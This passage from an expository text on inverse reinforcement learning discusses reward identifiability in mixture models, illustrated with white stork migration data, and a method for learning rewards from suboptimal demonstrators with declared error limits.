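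The theorem identifies standardised rewards, which again is weaker than strong identification. Giving the rewards a common size is also a convention, because we cannot distinguish an agent that chooses more randomly from one that cares less about everything. Zhu and colleagues prove that a mixture of KH standardised rewards with a single λ can never reproduce their model when H is at least 2. This holds only because the rewards have the same size. Otherwise, dividing each reward by each value of λ would give KH rewards that reproduce the model exactly.

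In their simulations with only ten decisions per trajectory, adding trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to sort the trajectories into groups. Longer trajectories improved both the estimates and the sorting.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. Under a standard criterion that penalises complexity, the best version had four rewards and three values of λ. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that flew southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Birds with a higher λ moved less regularly and tended to be further ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the leading birds explore for rising air while others follow them. If so, the irregular movements that the model treats as random may serve a purpose.

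### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A maximum-entropy observer assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. If a person chooses z nine times in ten and x otherwise, the observer concludes that z is better by 2.2λ. But people also often make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, out of habit or lack of skill.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They consider several demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far their average reward may fall short of the best possible. The observer keeps every reward for which all the demonstrators are within their limits. To fix the scale, each reward's values must be non-negative and add up to 1.

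Suppose the person who chooses z nine times in ten loses at most 0.1 on average compared with the best policy. If x is better than z by some amount, the person loses nine-tenths of that amount on average, so x can be better by at most about 0.11. The observer can therefore conclude that always choosing z is at most about 0.11 worse than the best policy, but not that z is better than x. A second demonstrator who always chooses z, with a limit of 0.05, reduces this bound to 0.05. Additional demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged.

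The aim is to recover the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the observer gets close to this set if the demonstrators' limits are small and some weighted average of their behaviour is close to that of the best policy. A set of poor demonstrators can also be enough, but only if every reward under which the best policy does badly puts at least one demonstrator outside their limit.

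They also construct data for which their own error bound can be made arbitrarily small, while the errors of a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay fixed. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake.

But this method requires the observer to know the limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes almost nothing. Even perfect limits leave a constant reward in the set, so the method gives less than weak identification, as does observing a perfectly optimal demonstrator.
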